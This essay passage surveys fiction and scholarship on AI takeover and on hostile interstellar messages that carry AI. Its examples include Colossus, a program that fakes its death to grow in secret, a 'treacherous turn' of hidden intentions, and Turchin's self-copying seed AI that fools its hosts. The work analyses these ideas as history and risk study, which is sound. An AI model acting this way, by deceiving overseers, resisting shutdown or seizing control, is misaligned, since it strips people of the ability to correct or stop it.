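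In the Fierce Network opinion piece *Where is your AI off switch now?*, Stephen Saunders makes much the same argument about present-day AI. He writes that an AI running through power grids, networks and data centres would not need to threaten anyone, since people would depend on it too much to turn it off. He presents this as an updated *Colossus*, but it is closer to Alfvén, because the harm would come from the shutdown, whereas Colossus punishes people for disobeying. People could therefore build substitutes and prepare for a shutdown without a machine trying to stop them.

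Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) begins with nearly the same premise as *Colossus*. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a computer to run a war that has become too complicated for people. One of the computers becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive and tortures for 109 years. It hates humans for giving it a mind but no freedom to use it. Unlike Colossus, it offers no terms that people can accept, and the narrator's only victory is to help the other four prisoners die.

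Talking to the computer works much better in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965). A computer called Alpha 60 governs a city where the authorities execute people for showing emotion, and a secret agent helps to bring it down by giving it a riddle about poetry and feeling. In "The Return of the Archons", a 1967 episode of the television series *Star Trek*, the computer Landru has kept a planet's people placid for thousands of years. Captain Kirk convinces Landru that it is harming them, and it destroys itself. Hipple calls this Kirk's usual way of dealing with tyrannical machines. The method depends on a computer that stops when it is convinced it is wrong, and nothing Forbin says has that effect on Colossus.

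Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) is about a program that learns to break into one computer after another, improves itself and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. No government decides to give it power, and it has no single site, like Colossus's mountain, that could be attacked.

### Help from Mars

Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), is set five years after the first novel but in the 22nd century. That does not fit Forbin's age, since he was in his early fifties in the first book and had been a baby when Truman was president. Dellinger's *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (2019) places all three novels in the 22nd century, which does not fit the first.

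In the sequel, Colossus has ended war and poverty as it promised, and staged battles between replica battleships have replaced national rivalries. When an adviser in the film called the computer "he", the President joked that the next step would be deification. Now a movement called the Sect does worship it. Colossus's secret police behead its opponents, and it experiments on people to learn about emotion. It tested whether an artist would give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he did. Forbin now works for Colossus and has accepted its rule, but Cleo, now his wife, secretly belongs to a group that wants to destroy it.

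Cleo is on a secluded beach with her son when she hears a radio transmission from Mars. The senders offer to help destroy Colossus and tell her to return the next day. She brings Edward Blake, who leads the group and controls what information goes into the computer. The senders ask for a circuit diagram of one of Colossus's input terminals and a sample of its data. The Sect then arrests Cleo, and Colossus sends her to Tahiti for one of its experiments. Blake tells Forbin what is happening to her there, and Forbin agrees to help. He travels in disguise to Newfoundland and then to Central Park in New York, where he receives a mathematical problem he cannot understand. Blake feeds it to Colossus, which starts making mistakes in its speech and breaks down while trying to warn Forbin of a danger from space.

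Like the team at Thorness, Forbin and Blake have carried out instructions from senders whose purpose they could not check. They have a better excuse, because every human plan against Colossus has failed and Cleo is its prisoner. But the Martians wanted Colossus shut down because it had foreseen a threat from Mars and was preparing to meet it. Blake is already trying to seize power when another transmission tells Forbin that the Martians are coming and that he must not restart the machine.

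In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) the Martians, who turn out to be the planet's two moons, demand half of the Earth's oxygen to shield them from radiation from the Crab Nebula, which would kill about a quarter of humanity. Blake restarts the original Colossus in its mountain, but it recommends going ahead with the plan because the Sun will one day swallow the Earth and people will need Mars as a refuge. Forbin takes command of the old-fashioned battleships, destroys the Martians' oxygen collector and is killed. Colossus then negotiates a much slower transfer of oxygen that people can survive. It had not proposed this while the collector was working, so Forbin's attack may have improved the terms. However, Colossus had already told Blake that a compromise might exist. The trilogy ends with Colossus back in control of nuclear weapons, as humanity's guardian until people learn to guard themselves.

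## The dangerous message from space after Hoyle, 1962–2026

Several writers, including Jones, used Hoyle and Elliot's premise after 1962. In Jones's version, the transmissions come from Mars. The others usually changed either what the instructions produce or whether the senders mean harm.

In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists study a message that may include instructions for making something dangerous, but they never establish what it means. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), as in *A for Andromeda*, people build a machine without knowing its purpose. Some fear it is a weapon, but it carries a small crew across the galaxy to meet the senders and brings them home. The film *Species* (1995) leaves out the computer but keeps the gift that wins people's trust, in this case a method for making limitless fuel, and the young woman grown to an alien design. The woman,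 Sil, goes on a killing spree while trying to breed.

The television series *Pluribus* (2025) has no machine either. Keith Cooper describes its opening in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (2026). Astronomers pick up a repeating 78-second signal from a star system 600 light-years away. The signal encodes a virus, which scientists make. It escapes from the laboratory and joins everyone on Earth except 13 people into a single mind. As at Thorness, the senders supply only information, and the recipients build what it describes.

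### From computer viruses to willing hosts

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a version of the idea in his non-fiction book *Mind Children* (1988). Alexey Turchin summarises it in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. People download an artificial intelligence from space, and it offers its owner new opportunities. It fools its hosts, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys the hosts and uses the planet's resources to send copies to other planets. Turchin compares this to how a virus or a digger wasp reproduces. In the first Andromeda novel the senders have a plan for the Earth, but Moravec's program only has to keep spreading, and its makers could have died out long before anyone receives it.

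Richard Carrigan of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory was more worried about computer viruses. In a 2004 paper he suggested that a signal might infect the computers of SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' machines to analyse radio data. He wanted researchers to decontaminate signals first, and defended the proposal in a second paper in 2006.

Programmers objected that aliens could not write code for computers they had never seen. Marcus Leech argued this at length in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*. A virus exploits a particular fault in particular software, and human attackers find such faults by studying the program or watching how it responds. Senders many light-years away can do neither. Even assuming that they knew human computers were binary and roughly how those computers organised memory, Leech put the chance of any single random attempt succeeding at about 1 in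 10<sup>2008</sup>. Several of the numbers behind that figure are guesses, but even if they were wrong by an enormous factor, Carrigan's virus would still have almost no chance of working.

A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) took the objection further and argued that a signal that did work as a virus would probably have come from Earth. The reader thought a "Trojan horse" made more sense, meaning a program that people choose to run because they do not know what it will do. According to Turchin, Carrigan's second paper had already suggested that a signal might contain bait to make people build a dangerous device, although Carrigan still believed that a virus could infect computers directly.

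### Turchin's five-part message

In his 2018 article, Turchin accepts most of the programmers' objection but argues that it does not matter, because people would do the translating. He calls the hostile-message scenario a "SETI-attack". The senders do not need to know anything about the recipients' computers if they describe a computer of their own. That computer can be very simple, since a machine with only a handful of basic operations can in principle run any program, given enough time and memory. The recipients could simulate it in software on their existing computers instead of building it.

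His hypothetical message has five parts. Hoyle and Elliot's has three, and only two of them match.

| Part of the message | Purpose in Turchin's scenario | Counterpart in *A for Andromeda* |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon | Leads astronomers to a weaker signal that carries the content | No separate beacon. A new telescope picks up the message itself during a trial run |
| Language lesson | Uses pictures to teach symbols, for example for electronic parts | None. Fleming recognises binary code, and the finished computer learns about people by questioning them |
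| Bait | Gives people a reason to run the program | None in the message. The computer supplies a missile interceptor and a healing enzyme later |
| Computer design | Describes a simple machine | The design of a computer far more powerful than any on Earth |
| Program | Carries out the attack. Turchin considers only this part essential | A program, with a separate set of data for it |

Turchin imagines senders who use bait, promising cures and energy, power over rival recipients, protection from an enemy or a connection to a galactic network. In Hoyle and Elliot's story, the British government builds its computer without any such promise, and the rewards come only after the machine is running. Turchin partly agrees that bait is unnecessary, because he expects that if tens of thousands of people had the program, somebody would run it out of curiosity.

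Rivalry would add to the pressure to run the program, because a country that knew a rival had received the message could not be sure the rival wouldn't run it, even if it promised not to. Burning the only known copy seems to end the danger at Thorness, but in Turchin's scenario anyone with a suitable receiver might collect another copy and could run it without a government's money.

### The speculative premises

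Turchin's argument that people would do the translating is fairly strong, but the rest of the scenario requires several things to be true at once. One is that an artificial intelligence capable of taking over can fit into a message. Turchin relies on Carrigan's estimate that a human mind amounts to about a gigabyte. At the 100 bits a second Turchin suggests, that would take about two and a half years to arrive. The largest AI models built so far are much bigger, but Turchin has in mind a "seed AI", a small program that learns and improves itself after it starts. Nobody knows how small such a program could be.

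The attack also requires other civilisations close enough to send a great deal of data but too far away to travel here easily. Turchin concedes that the attack would be useless if ships could cross the space between galaxies at nearly the speed of light, because the aliens would arrive soon after their signals.

He is more confident about the language lesson than the evidence allows. He thinks that any civilisation with a radio telescope would understand pictures, and that there is "no doubt" people would recognise them. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Michael Garrett (2026) describes A Sign in Space, an art and science project that released a simulated alien message for the public to decode. Thousands of people took part and extracted the message within days. They took another year to make out the picture in it, a diagram of amino acids, even though human beings had designed it. People might still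 succeed with a real message, but these results give little reason to expect quick or certain success.

Turchin's boldest premise, which he supports by analogy with natural selection, is that most messages would be hostile. He estimates that humanity spends about a hundred-millionth of its resources on sending messages to other civilisations. A civilisation taken over by a self-copying program would spend most of its resources on sending the program on, so it would produce about ten million times as many signals as an unaffected one. Even if only one civilisation in ten million had been taken over, a message would be as likely to come from it as from all the others together. But Turchin assumes that such attacks succeed, which is the point in dispute, and that humanity's spending is typical of civilisations nobody has observed. He also notes that competition between hostile messages should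 favour strong signals from many sources, which astronomers do not see.

He concludes that the necessary conditions are "not very probable", so people may regard the risk as minor, but he wants precautions because the result could be human extinction. He also describes a case in which running the program would be sensible. If humanity had a 1 per cent chance of surviving by itself, and the program had an even chance of saving it or killing it, running the program would make survival fifty times more likely. The benevolent senders he imagines know that young civilisations tend to destroy themselves, which is very close to the motive that Hoyle and Elliot gave their senders in *The Andromeda Breakthrough*. The argument depends on the even chance, and people who had only the senders' word for their good intentions would have no way to arrive at that figure.

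### Arguments for listening anyway

The best-known warning from 2018 is *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, by an astronomer and a physicist (Hippke and Learned, 2018). They conclude that nobody could be certain they had made a complex message safe. But they judge the risk "very small (but not zero)" and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

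Seth Shostak (2018), in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, replied that even this modest worry was excessive. Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, pointed out that aliens more than 40 light-years away would not yet know that people had personal computers, and aliens more than 80 light-years away would not know about computers at all. He added that SETI receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which would turn any message into "digital goo".

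The argument from distance is strong against Carrigan's virus but weak against a message that includes its own computer design, as Hoyle and Elliot's does. The point about averaging is true of the first detection, but astronomers who had found an artificial signal would presumably use more suitable equipment to look for its content.

Shostak has two better arguments. First, he finds it hard to think of anything people could do for such advanced aliens that they could not do more easily themselves. According to Turchin, the characters in Sagan's *Contact* reason similarly, deciding that aliens would have simpler ways to destroy life on Earth. A self-copying program like Moravec's is a possible exception, since it would need only somewhere to make more copies. Second, Shostak expects that people would understand a real message about as well as the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi would have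 understood digital television. The year that people spent on the picture in A Sign in Space supports him. If he is right, most messages would be harmless because nobody could follow the instructions, but this would also rule out most of the benefits that Hippke and Learned hope for.

### Rules for a real detection

Garrett, an astrophysicist at the University of Manchester, led the latest revision of the rules that SETI researchers have agreed to follow after a discovery. In Cooper's January 2026 article, Garrett calls the concern about harmful messages "legitimate". He says much depends on whether a signal carries information, because a plain tone has no content that could hurt anyone. He also says another civilisation might send a language model that would give people a huge insight into its world. Cooper adds that Garrett and the scientific community broadly agree that SETI is not dangerous,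 though it carries a small risk.

The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a non-governmental body based in Paris, first adopted the rules, which are voluntary, in 1989 and revised them in 2010. A task group began the latest update in 2022, and the academy's SETI committee approved it in a vote that ended in January 2026 (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, *A new version of the SETI protocols*, 2026). The IAA announced the result on 5 June and said that more than 350 researchers and practitioners had been involved (*The International Academy of Astronautics Adopts Updated Declaration of Principles*, 2026).

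Under the IAA's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), discoverers should first check a signal with other observatories. Once it is confirmed, they should promptly report it to the public, other scientists and the Secretary General of the United Nations, including any information they have found in the signal. They should store the data in at least two places in different parts of the world. Nobody should reply before international consultations. The Declaration has no rule about building a machine or running a program from a message.

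Cooper reports Garrett's view that the requirements for safe storage indirectly reduce the risk somewhat. That seems generous, because storage rules protect the data from loss or tampering, whereas Fleming wanted to protect people from what the data might do. A copy in a second country would also rule out an ending like the one at Thorness. Turchin wanted the rules to forbid anyone from following instructions or running programs from a message, and to keep the signal's exact origin and full content secret, whereas the Declaration favours openness.

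Secrecy may not be practical in any case. In *Beyond the Beacon*, published in October 2026, Garrett points out that other observatories cannot check a signal without knowing where to look, and that any well-equipped facility could record it after the announcement. The raw data would probably be widely available before anyone knew whether they contained a message. He argues that the risks of secrecy exceed those of disclosure, and describes his position as more measured than Hippke and Learned's. However, the IAA could add a rule against running an unknown program without requiring secrecy. It plans further guidelines, and Garrett suggests that they cover messages with usable content, but so far he has offered questions for discussion, not specific rules.

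Garrett is more concerned about what people would do to one another. Governments and large companies might race to decode a valuable message, and a company with its own computers and receivers would have no duty to publish what it found. He says earlier studies of such competition looked mainly at governments. Hoyle and Elliot had already included both a government and a company in 1961, with the British government and the trading group Intel.

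### Hoyle's place in histories of AI risk

Turchin begins his history of the hostile-message scenario with *A for Andromeda*, and Cooper calls it the first example in science fiction of a downloaded alien AI. General accounts of AI risk have paid Hoyle's story less attention. Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, posted under the name lukeprog, omits it. The timeline includes *R.U.R.* as the source of the idea that robots could threaten humanity's existence; "With Folded Hands" for the difficulty of putting complex human values into a machine's rules; and *Colossus* for the idea that an arms race could speed up a takeover by machines.

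It is also missing from the references of an influential 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. Good remarked that people outside science fiction seldom discussed how to keep such a machine under control, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

Neither man explained the omission, so any reason for it is an inference. Muehlhauser included only works that he thought had introduced an important new idea. When a reader proposed the film *The Terminator* (1984), he replied that he could not think of a new idea it had contributed. He might have said the same about Hoyle and Elliot's story, since stories of machines taking control were old by 1961. But he credits *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) with the "treacherous turn", in which a machine hides its intentions until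 it is strong enough to act on them. Sixteen years earlier, the Andromeda computer made itself useful while working to take over. It is much worse at deception than P1, since it kills Christine before it has won the government's trust, but the story could reasonably have been included.

A more likely reason is that people think of *A for Andromeda* as a story about aliens. Muehlhauser's timeline includes Moravec's *Mind Children*, but for its argument that humanity may need intelligent machines to survive other dangers, not for its program from space. It also lists Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a novel in which people find a dangerous alien AI, but only as further reading on machines that improve themselves. At least two of his sources therefore contained a version of Hoyle's idea, yet he gave the idea no entry. That suggests he considered it a separate subject, though he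 called the timeline incomplete and may have overlooked the serial.

The loss of the BBC's recordings probably explains less. The novel remained available, and *Colossus* kept its place in the timeline although few people went to see the film. The loss also cannot explain why Good did not mention the story, because he was writing only a few years after millions of British viewers had watched the serial. His paper was about machines that people design and that then improve on their own design, whereas the scientists at Thorness receive their design from someone else. He may have known the story and seen no reason to cite it.
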